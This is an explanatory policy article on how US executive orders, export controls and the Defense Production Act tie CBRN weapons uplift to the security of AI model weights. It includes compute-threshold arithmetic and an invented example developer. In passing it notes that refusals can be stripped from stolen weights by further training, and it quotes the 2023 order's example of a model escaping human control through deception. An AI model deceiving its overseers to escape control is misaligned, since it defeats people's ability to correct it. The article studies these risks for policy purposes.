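# How the United States Government Has Used CBRN Capability to Decide Which AI Model Weights Need Security

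## Model weights, weapons uplift and the powers of the US government

Since October 2023, the United States government has treated the risk that an AI model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon as one reason to ask how well the developer protects the model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, from theft. The executive order that first linked CBRN risk to the security of weights lasted less than fifteen months. The link has been loose, and officials have used legal powers of very different strength to ask developers to describe their security, invite them to hand over models for testing, and write controls on sending weights abroad.

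### What a stolen copy contains

A language model starts as a structure, called its architecture, filled with numbers that have no meaning yet. Training runs enormous amounts of text through the structure and adjusts the numbers repeatedly until the model predicts the text well. The trained model relies on those numbers for everything it can do, whether in chemistry or in French. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) defined each such number, called a weight, as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs".

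Model weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use, which makes them worth stealing. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). At that price, $1,000 buys about 150 million words of output. Rebuilding the weights without stealing them would require the computing power to train the model, the training data and the developer's technical tricks. A thief needs only enough computing power to run the copy and knowledge of the model's architecture, which it might be possible to work out from the weights.

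Someone who steals a model's weights can escape the developer's safeguards, which are of roughly two kinds. First, developers train the model to refuse certain requests. The effects of this training are stored in the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can remove them with a little more training. Second, developers use separate programs to filter questions and answers, and they watch for suspicious accounts. All of this happens on the developer's own servers, so it doesn't protect a copy of the weights running elsewhere. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications office, writes in its *Glossary* that users of models whose weights anyone can download "can remove superficial safeguards". The same is true of a stolen copy, which the developer never chose to release and cannot recall. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its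 day leaked irreversibly. Its examples are a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

This explains why a clause of the 2023 order counted a model as dangerous even if its developer sold it with safeguards.

Weights are also easier to guard than most of what an AI company knows. They fill a very large file, terabytes for a leading model in 2024, and hardly anyone on the staff needs to read all of it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with research know-how, which is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A company can put weights on a few secured servers, but a commercial model has to answer customers over the internet all day, so its developer cannot lock the weights in a disconnected room.

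Securing the weights of an open-weight model achieves nothing, because its developer has published them and a thief can simply download them. Weight security also does not stop a paying customer from jailbreaking a model, which means using prompts to get past its safeguards. If jailbreaking were easy enough, a would-be weapon maker would have little reason to steal the weights.

### Uplift, for a novice and for an expert

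CBRN is an old category from defence and emergency planning that groups four kinds of weapon with little in common technically. Chemical weapons poison people. Biological weapons infect them or use toxins from living things. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, while nuclear weapons cause a nuclear explosion. The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the uranium or plutonium, which an AI model cannot supply. Knowledge and laboratory skill are a larger part of the obstacle to making a biological weapon, which is a major reason people concerned about AI and weapons often worry about biology first.

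Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. A model that reproduces an alarming page from a textbook gives almost no uplift to somebody who has the textbook. To measure uplift properly, a tester has to find out how far people get with a library and a search engine, and then how much further they get with the model.

How much further a model gets someone depends on their expertise. A patient explanation of a standard technique, or of why a culture keeps dying, might get a first-year student past a point where most beginners give up, but it would teach nothing to a scientist who has worked with dangerous pathogens for ten years. The scientist might gain from a suggestion for altering an organism in an unpublished way, which the student could not carry out. So a model can give one kind of uplift without the other. Help for novices increases the number of people who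 could attempt an attack, while help for experts increases the worst harm that a small number of capable people could do.

The 2023 order's example of CBRN danger was a model that helps "non-experts". This example doesn't quite fit the threat of theft, because the attackers best able to break into a well-defended company are the intelligence services of large states, which can hire their own weapons scientists. The risk of helping novices is therefore a reason to secure weights mainly if less capable thieves can also get in, or if a state that steals a model later leaks it or passes it on. Both seem possible. But a model's usefulness to beginners doesn't by itself show how much a foreign government would gain by stealing it.

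### Three duties that are easy to confuse

Suppose officials conclude that a model gives serious uplift. They could place any of three duties on its developer.

A duty to report on security requires a developer to tell the government how it protects its model weights. Executive Order 14110, for example, directed the Commerce Department to require reports on the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting the weights of certain models. A company with poor security would have complied if it reported its measures truthfully.

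A testing duty would legally require developers to let the government find out what their models can do. Federal testing has been voluntary. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of Congress, describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, access to major new models before and after release. Testing shows officials what a thief would gain from stealing a model, but it does not make the theft harder. It may even give thieves another target, because sensitive details about models would collect in federal systems, as the Congressional Research Service observes of the testing scheme set up in June 2026.

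A duty to secure the weights requires the developer to meet a standard of protection. For example, a rule might allow employees to use the weights only through an interface that prevents copying, a measure RAND places at the third of its five security levels. A company that ignored the rule would be in breach even if it had reported everything, passed every test and lost nothing.

Export controls resemble this last duty, but a ban on sending weights to another country doesn't necessarily specify how the developer must secure the copy it keeps.

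### The legal instruments

An **executive order** is a written instruction from the president, usually to federal officials. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains that it has the force of law only where the president draws on a power from the Constitution or one that Congress has delegated. Executive orders mostly affect private companies indirectly. In Executive Order 14110, for example, the president invoked the Defense Production Act, a statute on industry and national defence, and told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from developers. An order stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, but the next president can revoke it with a signature unless Congress has written its terms into a statute. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order about union notices in federal contracts, which President Clinton revoked in 1993, President George W. Bush restored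 in 2001 and President Obama revoked again in 2009.

A **national security memorandum** is the same sort of instruction in the field of defence and intelligence. The name changes with the administration, and many of these documents stay classified for years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). The label makes no legal difference, and Richards cites a Justice Department opinion from 2000 to that effect. A memorandum directs departments and agencies, and it applies to a company only where the president already has some power over that company. For example, President Trump's memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI through shared information, joint testing and technical help. A new president can revoke a memorandum as easily as an order.

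An **agency rule** is harder to undo. Congress passes a statute that lets an agency fill in the details. The agency then publishes a proposal, takes public comments, typically for at least 30 days, responds to them and publishes a final text. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) quotes a federal appeals court as saying that a valid rule of this kind binds everyone as a statute does. Repealing a rule generally takes the same procedure as adopting it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* also notes, so a new president cannot simply revoke one by signing an order.

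Agencies can take shortcuts when making rules, however, and can get much of the effect of repealing a rule by not enforcing it. An agency may skip public comment for military or foreign affairs matters, or where it has good cause, and it may issue an "interim final rule" and take comments afterwards. The Commerce Department did that in January 2025 with its "AI diffusion" rule on advanced chips and AI. According to the department's summary in the Federal Register, the rule added a control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers have not published the weights. Morrison Foerster's legal briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that four months later, under President Trump, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime.

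A **statute** is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes again over a veto. It can bind companies directly, and a new president needs Congress to change it. State legislatures also pass statutes, which bind companies within the state's jurisdiction and can't be revoked by a president's order.

An **export licence** is permission from the government to send a controlled item abroad. The power to require one for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which, unlike earlier export statutes, has no expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) explains that, under the rules on "deemed exports", showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country.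 Each criminal violation carries penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. A licence can also carry conditions, and GAO, the audit office of Congress, has argued for consulting the other reviewing departments before anyone changes or removes them.

The government can impose a licence requirement on one company without writing a general rule. It does this with an is-informed letter, which notifies the company that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, and the public has no say in its issue or withdrawal. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department has used these unpublished letters for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, especially sales of chip-making equipment to China. On 12 June 2026 the department sent one to Anthropic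 about two of its models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this letter relied on powers over emerging technology and foreign military intelligence, not weapons of mass destruction, and press reports traced it to fears about the models' hacking abilities. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Commerce withdrew the restriction on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to several commitments on security and cooperation.

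### The agencies

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests models. It works by agreement with developers, who can legally decline to take part. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of dual-use technology and investigates violations, and unlike CAISI, it has coercive powers. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any licence application BIS receives.

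The Department of Energy knows the most about nuclear weapons. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the American stockpile, and its laboratories employ people cleared to judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct. The 2023 executive order told the department to build tools for checking whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats.

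The Department of Homeland Security deals with threats to people and infrastructure inside the country. Within the department, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has the best-known role in AI policy. CISA helps civilian agencies and private operators defend their networks.

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the NSA's director the job of deciding how much cyber capability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models may offer the government access for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. Under the order, this section cannot be read to authorize compulsory licensing, and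 the test for covered models does not consider chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capability.

### Main dates

| Date | Event | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which links CBRN capability to reports on weight security | Executive order |
| October 2024 | President Biden signs a memorandum on AI and national security | National security memorandum |
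| 13 January 2025 | BIS issues export controls on some closed model weights | Interim final rule |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Executive order |
| May 2025 | Commerce announces that it will rescind the January rule and will not enforce it | Enforcement policy |
| July 2025 | The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan | Policy document |
| September 2025 | California enacts a frontier AI law, SB 53 | State statute |
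| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with a threshold based on cyber capability | Executive order |
| 5 June 2026 | President Trump issues NSPM-11 | National security memorandum |
| 12 June 2026 | Commerce restricts foreign access to two Anthropic models | Is-informed letter |
| 30 June 2026 | Commerce lifts the restriction | Letter to the company |

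## October 2023: Executive Order 14110 ties weapons capability to reports on weight security

### The promises of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, three months before the order, the White House got eight voluntary commitments from some of the companies it was about to regulate: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The administration's fact sheet, archived by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), also announced that an executive order was coming.

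In one of the eight commitments, the companies promised to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to pay significant attention to whether a model lowered the barriers to biological, chemical and radiological weapons. The list omits nuclear weapons. In another, they promised to protect weights they had not released. The full text, in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, commits each company to limit access to the weights to staff whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment".

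The two promises don't refer to each other. A company promised the same protection for its weights whether or not its testers found that the model could help with a pathogen. The stated reason for protecting weights was commercial, since companies were to treat them as core intellectual property. The insider-threat programme had to match what the company already did for its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that guarded those poorly could keep the promise with a weak programme. The commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2.

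Eight more companies signed in September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version they signed, kept the clause on unreleased weights.

There was no procedure for checking any of this. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues reviewed what 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. For weight security, they looked for a description of the company's cybersecurity for weights, an insider-threat programme, and limits on who could access the weights. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two out of three, and only Anthropic had documented an insider-threat programme.

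These scores measure public disclosure. A company may have excellent security and a defensible policy of never describing it, and some signatories barely develop models at all. Still, outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept its promises, and the commitments gave the government no way to find out either. A mandatory report to the government could fill that gap without revealing security details to potential thieves.

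### The definition, clause by clause

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, introduced the "dual-use foundation model" as a legal category for the models that worried officials. "Dual-use" is an old export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses, and a foundation model is a general model that people adapt to many tasks. Section 3(k) defines the category first by how a model is built and then by what it can do.

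The model must be "trained on broad data", which excludes a tool trained only on, say, protein structures, even if a weapon maker would find it useful. It "generally uses self-supervision", meaning it learns by predicting missing parts of raw data, so nobody has to label the examples by hand. It must also have "at least tens of billions of parameters", which are in practice the weights. This sets a minimum size, though a vague one, and a model with the same skills but only five billion parameters would fall outside the definition. Finally, the model must be useful across a wide range of contexts, which is similar to the requirement for broad data but concerns how people use the model.

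These clauses fit awkwardly with Section 4.2(b), which set interim computing thresholds for reporting. The threshold was much lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but such a model could easily fail the clauses on broad data and size. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* also pointed out a more general problem, which is that the thresholds don't mention the definition of a dual-use foundation model, even though the required reports concern only models that meet it. The firm guessed that the drafters assumed any model above a threshold would automatically meet the definition.

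The definition's capability requirement covers a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" strong performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The words about modification matter most for theft. A developer cannot escape the definition by showing that its model refuses to discuss nerve agents if somebody could remove the refusals with a little extra training.

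The order does not define "easily" in terms of cost, time or skill. A modification that takes a hobbyist an afternoon surely counts, but one that takes a specialist team a month might not, although a foreign intelligence service could supply such a team. To learn whether a model "could be easily modified", a developer's red team has to remove the refusals and test what remains, because chatting with the finished product only shows how well the refusals work.

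The definition gives three examples of dangerous tasks, introduced by "such as by": making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use CBRN weapons; automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws; and escaping human control through deception. The CBRN example comes first, but its position has no legal effect. Because these are examples, a model could meet the definition without any skill in chemistry or biology, or through a danger that isn't listed.

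The CBRN example lists four verbs and four kinds of weapon, each list joined by "or", so a model that helped beginners with a single step towards a single kind of weapon could qualify. However, the help must lower the barrier "substantially", and the order doesn't specify a baseline. The baseline could be a library and a search engine, or it could be last year's model. If it is last year's model, then in a series of models that each improve a little on the one before, perhaps none would lower the barrier substantially, though the last might be far more dangerous than the first.

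The final sentence of section 3(k) keeps a model in the category even if the developer supplies it with technical safeguards against misuse. Combined with the words about easy modification, this makes the definition a test of the weights themselves, regardless of refusals and filters. That is the right test if the worry is theft. The definition is the closest the order comes to linking weapons capability with weight security.

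### Three kinds of report

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports "on an ongoing basis" from companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models or showing an intent to develop them. The requirement could therefore apply before anyone knew what the finished model could do.

The reports covered three subjects:

- **Training.** The company had to describe current and planned training, including how it protected the process against "sophisticated threats". The concern here is tampering, for instance by someone who slips altered data into the training set.
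- **Weights.** The company had to report who owned the weights and who possessed them, and which physical and cybersecurity measures it had taken to protect them.
- **Red-team results.** The company had to report how the model performed in tests based on guidance from NIST, along with what it had done to make the model safer.

NIST had 270 days to write its guidance. Until the guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on certain dangers, among them lower barriers to the development, acquisition and use of biological weapons by "non-state actors". This is narrower than section 3(k), which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Section 3(k) also refers to "non-experts" rather than "non-state actors". These are different groups, since a terrorist organisation with a trained microbiologist is a non-state actor but has an expert.

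The stopgap also covered only testing "that the company has conducted". Section 4.2 did not require companies to test their models for biological risk, so a company that had never done so had no results to report. Critics sometimes overstated this duty. At a March 2024 hearing, published as the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said developers would have to submit to government-run red-teaming. Section 4.2 required companies to report red-teaming results but not to hand over their models.

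### A duty to describe, with no standard to meet

The paragraph on weights requires companies to report the "measures taken" to protect them. It doesn't list measures a company must take, set a minimum level of protection, or require a company to guard a dangerous model better than a harmless one. The phrase "sophisticated threats" appears only in the paragraph on training, so the paragraph on weights doesn't specify which attackers a company should consider when describing its defences.

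Other parts of the order were more demanding. It told NIST to write guidance on secure software development for dual-use foundation models, which could have become a standard for weights if anyone had made it compulsory. Section 4.3 told officials to take steps towards making AI safety and security guidelines mandatory for operators of power grids, pipelines and other critical infrastructure, but the order gave no matching instruction for the companies that held the weights.

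Security rules for dangerous industries usually require more than reporting. RAND later examined seven American security compliance regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and described them as enforcing common standards. Under such a regime, an operator has to fix a security problem as well as report it.

Section 4.4, the part of the order about AI and CBRN threats, required studies and recommendations but did not supply the missing standard. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess how people might misuse AI to make CBRN weapons and to report to the president on which types of model posed a risk. It was also to recommend rules for the "training, deployment, publication, or use" of those models. That list does not mention theft, although rules about deployment would not constrain someone who stole a model. The Defense Department was to commission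 a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

The firmest provision in section 4.4 concerned DNA. Companies sell made-to-order genetic material, and a customer might order pieces of a dangerous organism. The order told the White House science office to create a framework for screening these orders. Agencies that fund life-sciences research would then require laboratories, as a condition of funding, to buy from suppliers that follow the framework. The order set no similar condition for companies with badly protected weights.

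### The order applied to an invented model

Suppose a company called Calder trains a model with 300 billion parameters on text from across the internet, using enough computation to cross the interim threshold. Its testers spend two days removing the model's refusals, then ask volunteers with no scientific training to plan the steps of a biological attack on paper. Those given the stripped model do far better than those given only a search engine. Calder's model clearly meets the first example in section 3(k), even though the version on sale still has its refusals.

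Calder keeps one copy of the weights in its own data centre and another with a cloud provider. An engineer has put a third on an office server because it made debugging quicker. Six hundred employees can read the files with just a password.

Calder has to tell the Commerce Department about the training run and the larger one it plans for next year. It has to report that it owns the weights, that the cloud provider holds a copy, and how it protects them. An honest report will include the office server, the six hundred people and the passwords. Calder also has to report the volunteers' results and the training that makes the model refuse.

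Once the company has filed its report, it has done everything section 4.2 requires. It may leave the third copy of the weights where it is and let all six hundred employees keep their access. Section 4.2 gives Commerce no power to make the company encrypt the files, vet the staff or watch for unusually large transfers out of the building.

Section 4.2 has no clause on reporting thefts. If someone stole the office copy, a lawyer could argue that Calder must report a theft it knows about, because it has to keep the government informed about who possesses the weights. That reading seems reasonable, but it rests on the word "possession" and doesn't cover thefts Calder fails to detect. Calder might well miss one, with six hundred people able to read the weights and no monitoring.

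If Calder had signed the July commitments, it would have promised to limit access to people who needed it and to run an insider programme. Companies that signed the voluntary commitments therefore promised more protection than the order required. The order added a legal duty to be candid, which is useful because an official who read Calder's report would know whom to brief on security. The government was already giving such briefings. According to GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, the White House adviser Anne Neuberger said that it had briefed leading AI companies on cyber threats. Calder would not have to change anything after a briefing, however.

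If Calder had reached the same result with less computation than the interim threshold, the volunteers would have done just as well. But no report would have been due unless Commerce had set different technical conditions.

### Whether the Defense Production Act could carry the duty

The order did not require stronger security for model weights, probably in part because of the statute behind it, the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the government direct industry for national defence.

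The order doesn't name a section of the Act. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concluded from the wording, and from later statements by the Commerce Department, that the order relied mainly on section 705. That section, which the U.S. Code (2023) lists under the heading "Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas", lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". It is hard to see how a power to compel answers could support a rule on how a company stores its files.

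A security standard would have needed a different part of the Act, Title I, which lets the government put its contracts first and allocate materials, services and facilities. The Institute for Law & AI suggested that the government could use this power to allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its conditions. But it called such a use unprecedentedly aggressive and noted that no administration had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. The order's lack of a minimum security requirement may therefore reflect what officials thought the statute would support more than what they wanted.

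Twenty state attorneys general, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, wrote to the Commerce Department in early 2024 to object even to the modest version. Reyes argued in a statement that the administration could not bypass Congress. At the House hearing the following month, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained that the order took a law meant to encourage production and used it to hold back innovation.

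Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, gave the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability the most careful form of the argument. Chilson said the Act deals with threats to American industry's ability to supply what defence and disaster recovery need. Chilson saw no such threat, because the United States led the world in AI, and argued that even if there were one, making companies file reports would not produce more AI. Chilson also argued that the president should not have acted first, because Congress was considering 28 bills on AI at the time.

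The first point depends on a narrow reading of what the Act is for. The statutory definition of "national defense", as set out by Morrison Foerster, includes homeland security, the protection of critical infrastructure, and preparation for hazards to the civilian population. A model that helps people make biological weapons could fall under the last of these without stretching the definition much. The lack of a war doesn't settle the question, because Executive Order 13603, which delegates powers under the Act, describes an industrial and technological base that must meet defence needs "in peacetime and in times of national emergency".

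Chilson's second point would also rule out the surveys that the Commerce Department has long conducted under section 705 of industries that matter for defence, including AI in 1994, since those surveys don't produce anything either. But defenders of the order do have to concede that the traditional survey is meant to find weaknesses in supply, such as a component that only one factory makes, while the order was meant to find out whether the product itself was dangerous.

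If Congress delegated the power in 1950 and has kept renewing it, a president who uses it is not bypassing Congress, and the dispute is still about what the statute covers. Representative Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, argued instead that Congress had left a vacuum. He told the hearing that the Congress then sitting, already in its second year, had passed 31 laws, half of which named post offices. This is a fair complaint, but Congress's failure to act doesn't give its powers to the president.

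The Institute for Law & AI called the public arguments against the order "legally dubious" but still considered its use of section 705 unusual, for two reasons. First, the order was issued in peacetime. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H.W. Bush objected that gathering such data from companies in peacetime would intrude on their owners and workers. Second, earlier surveys had covered a single point in time, while this reporting duty had no end date. The second reason seems more serious, because section 4.2 created a permanent flow of information from one industry to the government. Chilson had a point when he told the hearing that nothing in the order's reasoning would limit it to AI.

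The legal argument continued after the order ended. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) objected to a later idea, compulsory government vetting of new models. They argued that Title VII, the part of the Act that contains section 705, was meant to play a marginal role, and concluded that forcing a company to disclose its model to the government does not fit neatly under any power in the Act. The case against compulsory disclosure of a model is stronger than the case against the 2023 order, which called for records and test results.

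*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the order with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's February 2026 threat to use the Act against Anthropic, after the company resisted military uses of its model for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I. Biden's reporting duty looks mild by comparison, though it made it harder for any company to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. Nobody had sued over the reporting duty when the Institute for Law & AI wrote about it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

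Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, raised a more practical objection to the reports. She cited a warning by John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that the government would be assembling a "target list" for foreign spies, and pointed out that hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email the year before. Asked whether the department could keep the data from China, Thierer and Chilson said no, and Nicol Turner Lee, also of Brookings, said yes.

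Mace overstated what companies had to hand over when she spoke of "crown jewel secrets" shared every day, since the weights stayed with the developer. But her worry applies especially to the paragraph on weights, because an honest account of how Calder protects its model would also help someone steal it. Section 4.2 sets no rules for how Commerce should store the reports. Requiring developers to fix weaknesses would at least have made old reports less useful to a thief.

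### Non-experts and foreign spies

A test based on how much a model helps non-experts may not pick out the right models to guard, because the officials who warned about theft in 2023 mostly had states in mind. GovAI cites Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, who both warned that adversaries such as China might steal models to get ahead. A government with that motive wants a strong general model, and its weapons scientists have little use for help aimed at beginners.

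The test can therefore be both too broad and too narrow. A model that helps only novices meets the CBRN example even though it adds little to a state weapons programme. The example doesn't describe a model that helps only specialists, which a state would badly want.

The three dangers in section 3(k) are only examples, so a model that helps only experts could still fall in the category if that help counts as a serious risk to security under the general words. In practice, though, a company deciding what to test will look first at the dangers the order lists, and the order's interim red-teaming provision focused on non-state actors.

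A better reply considers what happens after a theft. The test about non-experts measures how much harm a model could do if anybody could get hold of it, which theft could make possible. The first thief may not be a state. The July commitments were largely about insiders, and a disgruntled engineer could sell a copy or post it online. Even if the thief is a state, it may guard the copy worse than the developer did, pass it to an armed group it sponsors, or publish it to hurt an American company. Once the weights are public, the number of people who could use them for a weapon depends on how much the model helps beginners, and would stay small if the model were useful only to experts.

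Executive Order 14110 refers to non-experts when it defines the danger and to sophisticated threats when it covers the security of training. This wording is at least compatible with the possibility that those who break in and those who eventually misuse the model are different people.

This reply justifies protecting a model like Calder's, but it doesn't establish how strong the protection should be. If the main fear is an insider or a criminal gang, then limiting access, monitoring use and banning stray copies would deal with much of it. Stopping a determined intelligence service costs far more and slows the company's own researchers. The case for doing so rests mostly on the model's general value to a rival state or on how much it could help experts, and the CBRN example measures neither. Anyone writing a security standard would have had to choose which of these attackers a company must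 be able to keep out. The order only required companies to describe their defences, so its drafters never had to make that choice.

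## Training compute as the legal stand-in for weapons capability, 2023 to 2026

Executive Order 14110 based its reporting requirement on how much computation, or compute, a company planned to use to train a model, which the company knows before training starts. The order's definition of a dangerous model could not determine which companies had to report, because a company can run tests like Calder's only on a trained model, and by then a thief could already have taken the weights.

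Section 4.2(b) of the White House order set an interim training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion additions and multiplications) for any model. The threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", which mostly means the letters that spell out DNA, RNA and proteins. The order required the Commerce Department to replace both thresholds with its own technical conditions and keep those up to date.

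Only the lower threshold was specific to CBRN weapons. Section 4.2(c) also used the general threshold of 10^26 operations in an interim test for whether a model that a foreigner trains on American cloud computers could help with hacking. Crossing the general threshold showed that a company's model was very large, but someone still had to find out whether the danger was nerve agents or hacking, or whether there was little danger at all.

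Computation on this scale is also hard to hide, because it takes many expensive chips. The order set a matching threshold for computing clusters, at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at full capacity, would pass the biology threshold in under 17 minutes and reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

### Counting the operations

For most language models, a short formula gives a decent estimate of training compute before anybody switches on a chip:

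C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) uses this estimate for models whose size and training data are public.

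| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented large model | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 | Just over the general line |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% of the general line |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (proteins) | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times the biology line |
| Evo 2 (DNA) | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 times the biology line |

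The general threshold was high for its time. Calder's 300-billion-parameter model would have needed about 56 trillion training tokens to cross it, more than three times as many as Meta used for Llama.

The Llama result matches the estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how developers train their models. For Evo 2, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, 2026) gives a rounder figure of 9 trillion DNA base pairs, which also comes to about 2.2 × 10^24. The formula fits Evo 2 less exactly than Llama because Arc Institute's *Evo 2* describes a hybrid design rather than the pure transformer that most language models use. But Evo 2 would fall below the biology line only if the formula overstated its compute by a factor of more than twenty.

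Repeated data can cause larger errors in compute estimates, as the protein model ESM3 shows. Its largest version has 98 billion parameters, and its developer, EvolutionaryScale, reported 771 billion unique training tokens. Those figures give an estimate of 4.5 × 10^23 operations, less than half the 1.07 × 10^24 that the developer reported. The gap disappears if the model went through the data a little over twice, because the calculation should count a token each time the model processes it. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) attribute the larger figure to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. That is almost certainly a mistake, since so small a model would have had to go through the data about 165 times. Training compute for the smallest version, which is the one anyone can download, was probably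 well under the biology threshold.

The total parameter count can also overstate training compute. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. A trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion at a time would need about 5 × 10^24 operations to train on 17 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the general threshold.

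### Which models crossed, and when

No company seems to have released a model above the order's general threshold of 10^26 operations while the order was in force. GPT-4, the leading model when President Biden signed the order, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate, roughly a fifth of the threshold. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its data above the threshold was xAI's Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. xAI released it in February 2025, the month after President Trump revoked the order.

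xAI had probably done much of the training while the order still applied, and the reporting duty extended to ongoing and planned training. The wording of the interim line is awkward here, because it refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. On a literal reading, a company crosses the line only when its run actually passes that number, which throws away the main advantage of using a quantity known in advance. The more sensible reading includes a run that the company plans to take past the line, since section 4.2(a) asks about plans.

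Some models already exceeded the compute threshold for biology when the order was issued. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeded it by a factor of six and that more than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of it. But researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap had finished training xTrimoPGLM-100B in June 2023, four months before the order, so the American reporting requirement did not apply to it.

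The order was more likely to cover two models released in 2024, the largest version of ESM3 and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules. Biohub's *ESM3*, the developer's announcement, puts the training compute for the largest ESM3 above 10^24 operations, more than ten times the order's threshold. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) puts AlphaFold 3 just over the threshold, at 1.38 × 10^23 operations. AlphaFold 3 learns from three-dimensional structures as well as sequences, so whether it counts depends on the meaning of "sequence data," which the order doesn't define. Evo 2 came out in February 2025, when the order was no longer in force, though the Arc Institute may have been training it while the order still applied.

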